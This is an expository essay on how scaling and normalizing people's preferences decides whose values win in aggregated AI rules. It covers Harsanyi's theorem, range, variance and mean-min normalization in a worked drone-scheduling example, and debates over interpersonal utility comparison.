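# How scaling people's preferences decides whose values win in aggregated AI rules

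## Why people's preferences share no common unit

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Elections do it by counting ballots. Economists and philosophers have long studied another method, which scores how much each person wants each option, adds up each option's scores, and picks the option with the highest total. Adding lets a strong preference outweigh a weak one, so a minority with a lot to lose can prevail over a majority that barely cares.

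The same problem comes up in artificial intelligence (AI), because a single system often affects people who disagree about how it should behave. An *aggregated AI rule* is an objective, constraint or threshold for an AI system, computed from the preferences of several people or groups. In training on human feedback, developers pool many people's comparisons between pairs of model responses and train the system on the pool, often through a reward model that scores responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that this largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Aggregated rules also arise in formal safety specifications, which state what a system must or must not bring about. *Safeguarded AI*, a call for research proposals that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention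 Agency (ARIA) issued in October 2024, asked for voting or bargaining methods to handle stakeholders' irreconcilable differences over goals and risk.

Building such a rule by adding up preferences requires numbers that can meaningfully be added. Each person's preferences can be expressed as numbers, but different people's numbers share no common unit.

### From gambles to numbers

Suppose a woman likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. This ranking doesn't show how far apart the fruits are in her preferences. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses gambles to measure those distances. The woman chooses between a strawberry for certain and a lottery ticket that gives her a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. She takes the ticket if the banana is nearly certain and keeps the strawberry if the coconut is nearly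 certain. At some probability of a banana in between, she is indifferent. That probability is the strawberry's score, on a scale where the coconut scores 0 and the banana scores 1. The strawberry scores 0.5 for a person who is indifferent at 50 per cent, and 0.25, much closer to the coconut, for a person who is indifferent at 25 per cent.

Numbers like these make up a *utility function*, which represents one person's preferences, including her preferences over gambles. A gamble's score, called its expected utility, is the sum of its outcomes' scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For the woman who scores the strawberry at 0.25, a coin toss between banana and coconut scores 0.5, so she prefers the toss.

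In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. First, the person can compare any two prospects. Second, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Third, their preference between two prospects does not reverse when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. Fourth, they prefer a gamble between the best and worst outcomes to a certain middling outcome if the chance of the best is high enough, but not if it is low enough. In experiments people often violate the third condition, so a utility function is an idealization of a real person. Adding different people's utilities remains difficult even if everyone meets all four conditions.

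Nothing in the procedure forced the choice of 0 and 1. Score the coconut 10 and the banana 50 instead. The strawberry, which she values exactly as much as a 25 per cent chance of the banana, now scores 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. The coin toss scores 30 and still beats it. All that has happened is that every old number has gone through the same formula, "multiply by 40 and add 10". In general, if u is a utility function for someone, then so is

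u′(x) = a · u(x) + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

The same formula converts the expected utility of every gamble, so whichever of two gambles scored higher before still does, and she would make the same choices. The relative gaps between her likings also stay the same, since the strawberry is a quarter of the way from coconut to banana on both scales. Only the zero and the size of the unit change, and these were arbitrary to begin with, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put the freezing point of water at 0 and 32 and use degrees of different sizes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the same holds if the scale is based on different fruits, for instance because grapes become available and she likes them even more than bananas.

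### Adding two people's numbers

For example, a town's AI information service could either answer medical questions in full or refer callers to a nurse. Ann wants full answers and Bob wants referral. If each person's favourite scores 1 and the other option scores 0, both options total 1 and tie.

If we multiply Bob's numbers by 10, referral wins by 10 to 1, and if we multiply Ann's instead, full answers win by the same margin. In both cases, the numbers still represent each person's preferences correctly. Asking Ann and Bob about gambles would not help us choose a scale. With only two options, Ann takes whichever gamble makes full answers more likely and Bob takes whichever makes referral more likely, whatever the scale.

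Adding a constant to one person's numbers, by contrast, doesn't change the winner. If Ann's numbers all go up by 100, both totals go up by 100. Utilitarianism holds that the best option is the one with the largest sum of utilities. Harsanyi (2008) notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that it doesn't need a common zero, but that "we cannot add different people's utilities" until they are in the same units. In the town, full answers win exactly when the gap between Ann's two numbers is larger than the gap between Bob's, and the choice of units determines the size of each gap.

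Adding more options does not solve this problem. The online essay *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example with three options, X, Y and Z. One person scores them 0, 1 and 3, and the other scores them 0, 2000 and 1000. Y wins by 2001 to 1003. The first person complains that the second has cheated by using big numbers, and proposes dividing the second person's scores by a thousand, after which Z wins by 4 to 3. The second person's choices between gambles can show that he puts Z halfway between X and Y, but not whether his score of 1000 represents a strong preference or a weak one.

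The essay also describes a version of the problem with only one person. She is sure that she prefers C to B and B to A, but not by how much. She thinks it equally likely that C is twice as far above A as B is, or ten times as far. She must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of C and otherwise A. If the scale sets A at 0 and B at 1, the gamble wins, with an average of 1.2 against 1 for B. If it sets A at 0 and C at 1, B wins, with an average of 0.3 against 0.2 for the gamble. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations. Comparing her two possible sets of preferences raises the same problem as comparing Ann's with Bob's, which is why the problem also matters to people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

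### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

One might wonder why anybody would add utilities at all, given this. The best-known answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose each person's preferences meet the four conditions above, and suppose the ranking made on behalf of society meets them as well. Suppose also that whenever every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. Then the value of any option x to society must take the form

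W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

give or take a constant, where uᵢ is the utility function of person i and wᵢ is a fixed weight for that person. Social value is a weighted sum. This is a strong conclusion from rather mild premises, since none of them mentions adding.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Each person's scale therefore runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple scores *a* on Ann's scale, and a strawberry scores *s* on Bob's. A social scale assigns 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. On that scale, *w* is the value if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* is the value of the reverse.

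Ann is indifferent between an apple and a chance a of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, society must share her indifference, so giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is worth a · w. By the same reasoning, giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry is worth s · v. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so neither prefers one toss to the other, and society must be indifferent too. The first toss is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob". The second is worth half of a · w plus half of s · v. So "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth a · w + s · v.

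A critic can object to the argument's use of coin tosses. The second toss always leaves either Ann or Bob with a coconut while the other does well, so someone who cares about equality might prefer the first. Some philosophers therefore accept that society should follow unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain, but not between risky ones. Even if we grant the premises, Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine the weights. The number w is the social value of giving Ann everything on her scale and Bob nothing on his, and it comes from the social ranking, which the theorem takes as given.

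The premises barely constrain the weights. The 1955 form of the condition, which concerns only indifference, allows weights to be zero or negative. A stronger condition, that society must prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, makes every weight positive, but Bob's can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

A weight also means nothing until someone has fixed the scale of the utilities it multiplies. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, W stays the same. We can even choose each person's unit so that every weight equals 1. W is then the plain sum of Ann's utility and Bob's, but the choice of units still determines how much each person counts. The person who gave the XYZ example wrote in the discussion below the essay that "there's no such thing as an unweighted sum."

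Requiring equal weights for fairness does not settle who wins, because the result still depends on how each person's preferences are scaled. In the town, equal weights produced a tie, a win for Ann and a win for Bob, each on a different scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive a common scale from a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But to apply this principle, one must already be able to tell when Ann and Bob are at the same level, so the derivation relies on a comparison between them as a premise.

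John Broome held that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive them from a social ranking judged to be fair. Harsanyi himself thought that a person whose choices meet the theorem's conditions acts *as if* he had compared people's gains, even if he lacks the facts to do it properly, much as a rational gambler acts as if he had probabilities for everything. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, and his reading seems the most useful one for aggregated rules. An engineer who adds up users' utilities has settled how much of a gain to Ann offsets a loss to Bob, even if she never considered the question.

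The economist Amartya Sen also raised an objection that Mongin (1994) takes up. Sen wanted a foundation for utilitarianism that first works out each person's utilities independently, then keeps the weights fixed when the utilities change. Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences. If Bob stops liking strawberries, the theorem permits a new pair of weights for him and Ann without giving a reason for the change. Mongin responded by proving a version that covers many possible sets of preferences at once.

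Researchers on AI training now cite the theorem as a reason to add people's utilities together. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives it as the motivation for learning a single reward function that sums users' utilities, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to justify considering only weighted sums. The theorem does support using a weighted sum, but it doesn't help choose the weights, which are an input in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework.

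### Where a unit might come from

Two thermometers can be checked against each other by putting them in the same bath of water. In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa observed that there seems to be no such "outside thing" for checking two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out what could serve as one. It must be something that everyone wants more of, and adding the same amount of it to two options must never change how anyone ranks them. Money is the obvious candidate, if people's other preferences do not change as they get richer. Where such a yardstick exists, it makes sense to measure everyone's gains in it and add them.

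There may be no common unit, since a unit has to be some change that everyone would welcome. There may also be several. Suppose Ann would give up £50 a month, or one hour of her time, to have full answers from the town's service, while Bob would give up £20, or four hours, to have referral, and each would always trade hours for pounds at the same personal rate. Ann's gain is larger when measured in pounds, but Bob's is larger when measured in hours. Caradonna and Raines accept that different common units will generally produce different social rankings, and that choosing among them requires further economic or moral considerations.

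One such consideration is an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Harsanyi gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy the evening most. He distinguishes this from judging which friend is better off overall, which is a comparison of levels and matters to theories that put the worst-off first. Sums require only the comparison of gains. People have long disputed whether such a judgement can be true or false, or merely expresses the values of the person making it.

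The alternative is to apply a formula. A *normalization* is a rule for rescaling every person's utility function so that the results can be added, for example by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Nobody has to judge how strongly Ann or Bob feels, which is much of its appeal when a computer is handling thousands of strangers' preferences. The 0-to-1 formula produces the town's tie by treating the distance from Ann's worst option to her best as equal to the distance from Bob's worst to his, although neither of them ever expressed a preference about that.

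## How the choice of scale changes the winner: a worked example

With only two options, as in the town, every normalization leaves Ann and Bob tied, because scaling preserves only which option each of them prefers. With three or more options, different formulas can produce different winners. In the following invented example, three common formulas give three different winners from the same preferences.

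A city is choosing a rule for the AI controller that schedules its delivery drones. There are four candidates:

- A: daytime flights only.
- B: commercial flights at all hours, with medical flights waiting their turn.
- C: medical flights only, at all hours.
- D: the same as A, plus a fee on each commercial delivery.

These four make up the *menu*, the set of options that the city chooses from and that we scale preferences over. Three groups of equal size have a stake in the choice, and everyone within a group has the same preferences.

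| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shop owners | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Home patients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Residents care only about quiet nights. Shop owners like B best, and like A only slightly better than C. Patients treated at home may need medicine at any hour, so a drone that waits its turn is no better for them than one that doesn't fly at night.

### Three formulas and three winners

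Here u(x) is a group's utility for option x, and min, max and mean are the group's lowest, highest and average utility across all options on the menu.

*Range normalization* sets each group's worst option at 0 and its best at 1:

(u(x) − min) / (max − min)

The numbers above already run from 0 to 1, so they stay as they are. A gets 1 from the residents and 0.1 from the shop owners, a total of 1.10. B and C get 1.00 each and D gets 1.05. A wins only because the shop owners like it slightly.

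*Variance normalization* gives each group's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average:

(u(x) − mean) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The shop owners' mean is 1.15 / 4 = 0.2875, and the squares of the four distances from it average 0.1705, so their σ is √0.1705 = 0.413. For the residents σ is 0.5, and for the patients 0.433. Subtracting the mean lowers all four totals equally, so we can skip it and just divide by σ. B wins with 1 / 0.413 = 2.42, ahead of C with 1 / 0.433 = 2.31 and A with 1 / 0.5 + 0.1 / 0.413 = 2.24.

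*Mean-min normalization* makes the gap between the average option and the worst one the same for every group:

(u(x) − min) / (mean − min)

Since every group's minimum is 0, this means dividing each group's scores by their mean. Dividing by the sum of the group's four scores instead gives the same winner and rounder numbers. The sums are 2 for residents, 1.15 for shop owners and 1 for patients. C wins with 1.00, ahead of B with 1 / 1.15 = 0.87 and A with 1/2 + 0.1 / 1.15 = 0.59.

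| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | **1.10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | A |
| Variance | 2.24 | **2.42** | 2.31 | 2.12 | B |
| Mean-min | 0.59 | 0.87 | **1.00** | 0.54 | C |

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that mean-min is equivalent to a scale Amartya Sen mentioned in 1970, which sets a person's worst option at 0 and makes the values of all their options sum to 1. Sen used it to show that the 0-to-1 scale had no special claim to fairness. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay on the same family of methods, treats the mean as the expected value of a policy picked at random. Mean-min therefore equalizes, across people, the distance between a random policy and the worst one, a distance the essay's author doesn't find meaningful.

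Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods nevertheless use something very close to mean-min by default. They assume that each person's utilities sum to 1, which is the same as mean-min if each person's worst option scores 0. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, calls this assumption standard in the field and asks why researchers make it if people's real utilities don't sum to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) still adopts it, on the grounds that this follows the literature.

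### Deleting an option that cannot win

Residents and patients are indifferent between A and D, and shop owners prefer A because it spares them the fee. D is *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so it cannot win under any scale that gives every group some weight. Suppose an official therefore removes D from the list and the city recalculates.

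| Without D | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | **1.10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | A |
| Variance | **2.34** | 2.22 | 2.12 | A |
| Mean-min | **1.09** | 0.91 | 1.00 | A |

Now A wins under all three. No group has changed its mind about A, B or C.

D mattered because it entered each group's average. For residents, D was a second good option. Their scores sum to 2 with D and 1 without it, so under mean-min deleting D doubles what a quiet night is worth. For patients, D was another bad option and added nothing to their sum. Deleting D has a smaller effect under variance scaling. The residents' standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.471 and the patients' rises from 0.433 to 0.471, so both groups now count equally.

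Some groups, like the residents, find a share p of the menu acceptable and the rest equally bad. Mean-min multiplies such a group's 0-to-1 scores by 1/p, so each extra version of what they want reduces their influence. Variance normalization multiplies the scores by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when they accept exactly half the menu, as the residents do while D is on it.

Whoever draws up the menu therefore has a good deal of power. In a city that uses mean-min, an official who wants C can get it without arguing for it, by proposing a slightly worse copy of A. The proposal can even look like a concession to the residents. An exact copy of A would also work.

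*Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five methods and finds that only range normalization is unaffected when someone adds or removes a duplicate option. But range normalization depends wholly on each group's best and worst options, and a new option can change those. For example, a fifth rule, E, could be B with noisier drones. Shop owners and patients like E exactly as much as B, but residents hate it. Residents would be indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and E, so E scores −1 on their old scale. Rescaling puts E at 0, raises B and C to 0.5, and leaves A at 1. The totals are now 1.10 for A and 1.50 each for B and C, so adding E makes A lose to both, even though nobody prefers E to B.

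A commenter on a companion essay, *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, describes a general way to weaken one side, which is to fill the model with impossible outcomes that this side finds wonderful or terrible and the other side barely cares about. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book founded the modern theory of social choice, had already called adding 0-to-1 scores "extremely unsatisfactory" because of its sensitivity to dominated options.

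### Whether such options should count

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from David Pearce to argue that an option can deserve influence on the result even if nobody could choose it. Five children face a choice between x and y. Four of them prefer x, which gives each of them 1001 toys instead of 1000. The fifth prefers y, because only y cures the child's fatal illness. If we scale each child's preferences over these two options alone, x wins by 4 to 1. Suppose we add four options that cannot actually happen, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies instead. One extra toy then takes up only a tiny part of each of those children's scales, and y wins.

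So outside options can show how strongly people feel, which is what the scale is meant to measure. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) also starts from the view that evidence of strength has to come from comparisons with further options. But adding the dying children changes the arithmetic in exactly the same way as adding the noisy drones. Whether an added option corrects the scale or biases it depends on whether the option belongs in the comparison, which none of the three formulas can determine.

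One remedy is to ignore dominated options when setting the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) measures each person's range only over the *Pareto frontier*, the options and lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the drone case this excludes D and E, and A wins whether or not they are on the list. This is a real improvement, but someone determined to rig the result can still do so. Suppose the noisier drones are also slightly cheaper, so that shop owners score E at 1.01. E is then no longer dominated, so it counts toward the scale again, and C wins with 1.50 to B's 1.49 and A's 1.10.

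Another remedy is to scale preferences over every possible option, whether or not it is available today. This satisfies what Peitler and Schlag call *menu independence*, the requirement that removing options from the menu never changes how the rest compare. Deleting D from the day's menu would not change how the other options compare, because D would remain in the wider set used for scaling. But somebody has to decide which options are possible. Peitler and Schlag remark that under an earlier rule, which leaves its reference set open, a planner could "justify nearly any decision by handpicking the relevant set". Their own rule avoids this problem only if the set of possible options is settled before anyone knows which choice it will favour.

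*Statistical normalization methods* calls the two approaches narrow and broad. Narrow scaling resets the scale for each menu of options, while broad scaling sets it over all the decisions one might face. The paper prefers broad scaling, partly because narrow scaling can produce cycles. Its proof concerns moral theories held with different degrees of confidence, but the same numbers work for groups of people. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three rules Z, Y, X from best to worst, 30 per cent rank them X, Z, Y, and 30 per cent rank them Y, X, Z. With only two rules on the menu, any of these formulas reduces to a majority vote. Y beats X by 70 to 30, Z beats Y by 70 to 30, and X beats Z by 60 to 40. A city that took the rules two at a time could keep replacing one with another for ever.

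The broad approach also allows some decisions to matter more to one group than to another. A choice about night flights could matter little to shop owners and a great deal to patients, whereas narrow scaling treats every decision as equally important to both. But the broad approach requires knowing roughly where A, B and C fall among all the rules the city might ever consider. The paper concedes that people will often have very little idea, and replies that it is describing the correct standard, which need not be a usable procedure. That may be an adequate reply in philosophy, but a city configuring a drone controller needs a procedure it can use. A comment below *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that methods which list every possible action are often impractical for a computer, or open to exploitation by whoever writes the list. The commenter suggests estimating from a sample, and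 thinks some form of variance scaling suits that best.

The menu also matters when developers train AI systems on human comparisons. The standard method for fitting a reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, so the mix of answers affects the ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest when trained on one set of comparisons. It scored art highest after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, although the judges' tastes were the same. A modified method, which gives less weight to answers that resemble others, kept the scores roughly steady. The researchers built the example to show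 the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how often near-copies distort real training data.

### Which preferences each scale favours

Even when everyone accepts the menu, different formulas favour different groups. The *implied weight* of a group is how much its preferences count against another group's after normalization. One way to measure it is the gap between the group's normalized scores for its best and worst options. In the four-rule drone case, variance normalization makes that gap 2.00 for residents, 2.42 for shop owners and 2.31 for patients, which is why B beats A.

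The weights depend on the shape of a group's preferences. The residents' preferences are *two-level* because they find each rule either acceptable or unacceptable. The patients' are *single-issue* because one rule gives them what they need and the others are equally useless. A third common shape is *graded*, with each option a step worse than the one before, such as 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If three equal groups had these three shapes on a four-option menu, the total weight would divide as follows.

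| Shape of preference | Scores | Range | Variance | Mean-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 1, 1, 0, 0 | **33%** | 29% | 25% |
| Single-issue | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | **50%** |
| Graded | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 33% | **38%** | 25% |

Each shape does best under a different formula. Range gives the three groups equal weight in the table only because the table measures weight by the gap between best and worst, which range equalizes. If we instead measure weight by the average gap between two of the four options drawn at random, range gives the two-level group 0.67, the graded group 0.56 and the single-issue group 0.50. People who see every option as either fine or intolerable get more influence over a typical choice than people who see degrees. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects range on these grounds and argues that variance is the better way to give everyone an equal say.

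Among single-issue groups, mean-min favors only those that badly want one option. A group that badly fears one option and accepts the other three has scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its average is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for a group that wants only one option, so it gets a third of that group's weight. Range and variance scaling give the two groups equal weight.

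## Can one person's gain be measured against another's?

In the drone example, the choice of formula decides whether residents, shop owners or patients get their way. If there is a fact about how much quiet nights are worth to residents compared with what night deliveries are worth to shop owners, the city can look for the formula that comes closest to it. If there is no such fact, picking a formula looks a lot like picking a winner. The argument for that second view has three premises and a conclusion:

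1. People's preferences, even over gambles, do not fix the unit for adding them up.
2. The unit can decide which option wins, and so which group gets what it wants.
3. No further fact settles which unit is right.
4. So whoever sets the unit takes a side between groups.

A choice is *political*, as the word is used here, if it settles whose interests prevail where reasonable people disagree, whatever the motive behind it. An engineer who uses variance scaling because it was the software's default decides between residents and shop owners just as much as an official who wanted B all along. Some economists use the word more broadly. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes a view on which a choice is political whenever no option is better for everyone. By that standard, curing the dying child when it means one toy fewer for each of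 the other four would be political, but on the narrower definition it isn't, because no reasonable person would object.

Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premise 2 is only the claim that the unit *can* decide the outcome, and it holds in the drone example. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3.

The city needs only a small part of the missing fact to choose a rule. Suppose there is a true common unit for measuring gains. Let r be how much residents gain, in that unit, when their worst rule is replaced by their best, and let s and p be the same for shop owners and patients. Then A is worth r + 0.1s, B is worth s, and C is worth p. To choose between A and B, the city needs to know only whether r is more than 0.9s.

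### Robbins and the missing test

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that no observation could show how one person's gain compares with another's. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, he attacked a popular argument for redistribution. Its supporters said that people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so moving a pound from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one person values each extra pound less than the last, but he objected to inferring from this that a rich person values a pound less than a poor person does.

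We can find out whether someone prefers bread to cake by asking him or watching what he buys, but neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B may themselves disagree, and examining their bloodstreams would be, in Robbins's words, "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilization who says that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We could call this view hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but we could not prove it false, just as we could not prove that everyone's capacity for satisfaction is equal.

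Robbins was happy for people to keep making such comparisons. He was willing to treat everyone's capacity for satisfaction as equal, for convenience or out of moral obligation, provided that nobody called this science. An article on the website Mises Wire quotes him in 1938 describing his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and saying that calculations that do not treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". Robbins thus accepts premise 3 but thinks some scales are better than others.

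### Harsanyi's answer

One objection to Robbins is that the assumption of equality is better justified than the visitor's claim, because the visitor asserts a difference that has no observable effect, and scientists do not normally take such assertions seriously. Harsanyi argued along these lines. He treated an interpersonal comparison as an estimate of a fact. To judge how much referral matters to Bob, you imagine being in Bob's position with his tastes rather than your own. The estimate may be wrong, but learning more about Bob should improve it.

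Imagination alone can't show that Bob feels what you imagine, so Harsanyi added the assumption that two people with similar preferences and reactions get the same utility from similar situations. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, by the philosopher Christian List (2002), examines this assumption. In the nineteenth century, the economist Stanley Jevons had suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody would ever discover the difference if all its feelings were larger in the same proportion. Harsanyi called the idea of such a hidden difference "a completely gratuitous hypothesis".

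The philosopher Donald Davidson stated the sceptic's reply, that when the evidence can't distinguish sameness from difference, there is no scientific reason to assume either. That seems too strict, because it would also stop us from assuming that other people's toothaches feel anything like our own.

A more serious problem for aggregated rules is that Harsanyi's assumption covers people who are alike, while residents and shop owners are in dispute because they differ. Harsanyi answered that differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing, education and bodily constitution. Once we allow for these, he argued, people's psychology should be much the same, and with a good enough science we could work out how each difference affects a person's utility. But nobody has such a science for drone noise. Two careful, well-informed people could imagine the residents' nights and reach different estimates,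 one r = 0.8s and the other r = 1.1s. The first would choose B over A, and the second A over B.

### What would count as evidence

List distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy, which sceptics often confuse. Evidence *underdetermines* a claim if a rival claim fits all the observations equally well. The matter is *indeterminate* if there is also no fact about which claim is right. For example, nobody can now find out how many fish Julius Caesar ate, but there was a number. Premise 3 is worded as a claim that the right scale is indeterminate, but Robbins's point that we have no test for it shows only that the evidence underdetermines the scale.

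List then asks how much it would help to have better evidence than anyone is likely to get. Suppose a brain scanner gives a reading whenever someone moves from one option to another, and a person's larger gains always produce higher readings. It shows 60 for Ann when the town's service gives full answers and 40 for Bob when the service refers callers to a nurse. Ann seems to gain more. But a sceptic can multiply Bob's utilities by 10 and suppose that his brain gives off a tenth as much signal for each unit of gain. The readings stay the same, but now Bob gains more. However good the scanner is, its readings can supply a common unit only if we assume that gains turn into readings in the same way in everyone.

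Somebody also has to decide what the scanner should measure. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* puts the choice of what to compare before the question of whether we can compare it. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, lists candidates that include momentary pleasure, satisfaction with life as a whole, and the preferences people would have if they were fully informed. A contented slave may score higher than a self-pitying millionaire on momentary pleasure but far lower on freedom. So people who agree about the facts of two brains could still disagree about whose gain is larger.

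List's other method, which needs no scanner, takes two reference states, such as severe deprivation and having all the resources one could use, and stipulates that moving from the first to the second is worth the same to everyone. People's choices between gambles can then show how much they value other things relative to that move. Suppose Ann values getting full answers as much as a 2-percentage-point better chance of plenty instead of deprivation, and Bob values getting referral as much as a 5-point better chance. Referral wins by 0.05 to 0.02. Unlike the endpoints of the 0-to-1 formula, List's reference states stay the same when the available options change, though he allows that different people may need different ones, since what leaves one person deprived may not deprive another.

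He concludes that comparisons are possible even though observation alone cannot establish them. He draws a parallel with translation, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine in which a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and every observation fits both. Translators choose "rabbit" because it is simpler and conventional, and they still translate well.

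The parallel supports List's claim that comparisons are possible more than it supports the idea that they are neutral. Choosing "rabbit" over "rabbit part" in a dictionary harms no one, but a choice of scale can result in drones flying over someone's bedroom at three in the morning. List answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that one can give reasons for choosing particular reference states. But he acknowledges that those reasons are normative, so this approach does not refute premise 3. His other approach avoids premise 3 only if everyone does in fact turn gains into readings in the same way, and not merely if that is a sensible assumption.

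### Counting noticeable steps

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive as a unit that should count the same for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, show how to find such a unit in ordinary choices.

Their starting point is an example from Duncan Luce. Most people can't tell a cup of coffee from the same cup with one more grain of sugar, nor that cup from one with two more grains, and so on. They are indifferent at each step, but not between no sugar and five spoonfuls. To represent such a person we need a utility function u and a threshold δ, called the *just-noticeable difference*. She prefers x to y exactly when

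u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Psychologists usually set the threshold at the smallest difference that someone detects 75 per cent of the time. Multiplying u by 10 also multiplies δ by 10, so u/δ does not change. Dividing by δ therefore removes the free choice of unit that made Ann's and Bob's numbers impossible to add. The result is a count of noticeable steps, which is a matter of psychology.

Argenziano and Gilboa turn the count into a rule for society with one assumption, that society prefers a change affecting only one person exactly when that person does. Society is then neither more nor less sensitive to the change than that person is. One noticeable step for either Ann or Bob is just enough to reach society's threshold, so the two steps must be worth the same to society. When every difference is a whole number of steps, society ranks options by the sum of everyone's u/δ. If full answers put Ann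 five steps up and Bob three steps down, society prefers full answers.

This often gives the results people expect. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park and another driver may not, so the disabled driver gets the nearest space. A hundred dollars makes many noticeable differences to a poor person and few, if any, to a rich one.

Suppose two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, are to be divided between a connoisseur and someone who can hardly tell them apart. Counting the steps in quality that each person can notice gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who may have acquired a refined palate by being rich enough to drink well. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that tastes can be taught. If the novice drinks some good wine now, two people will notice the difference later, and the total over both periods may be higher. This is a reasonable answer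 for people who have the ability and time to learn, but someone who will never acquire the taste still gets the worse bottle.

Another worry is that a planner might take one cent from each of a million people, none of whom would notice, to make one person rich. Argenziano and Gilboa's assumption does not justify this, because it applies only when everyone else's share stays exactly the same.

The unit does not by itself refute premise 3. Argenziano and Gilboa themselves say that finding two steps of gain for one person and one step of loss for another does not establish that society should prefer the change. A planner could count each of Bob's steps twice and still side with the affected person whenever that person has a clear preference. Only the other half of the assumption, that society should ignore whatever the affected person can't notice, rules this out. Psychology could measure how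 many steps Ann and Bob each perceive, but it could not establish that a person who perceives fine differences should count for more than one who perceives only coarse ones.

### Rough comparisons

Everyone so far has either looked for an exact unit or denied that there is one. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that many everyday judgements need only a rough comparison. Nero may have enjoyed himself when Rome burned, but few people would say that his gain outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. They can judge this without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and a shopkeeper's grief. If there were a million other Romans and each lost as much, on his own 0-to-1 scale, as Nero gained on his, Nero's gain would outweigh their losses only if a unit on his scale were worth more than a million times as much as a unit on theirs.

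Sen's method allows the weights to vary within a range, and ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher total at every weighting in the range. This ranks more pairs of options than unanimity does, and usually fewer than a single set of weights would. In the drone example, suppose the city can show only that no group's gain from worst rule to best is more than twice another's. Then Sen's method can't rank any two of A, B and C. If the city could show that the three gains were within 5 per cent of one another, A would rank above all the others.

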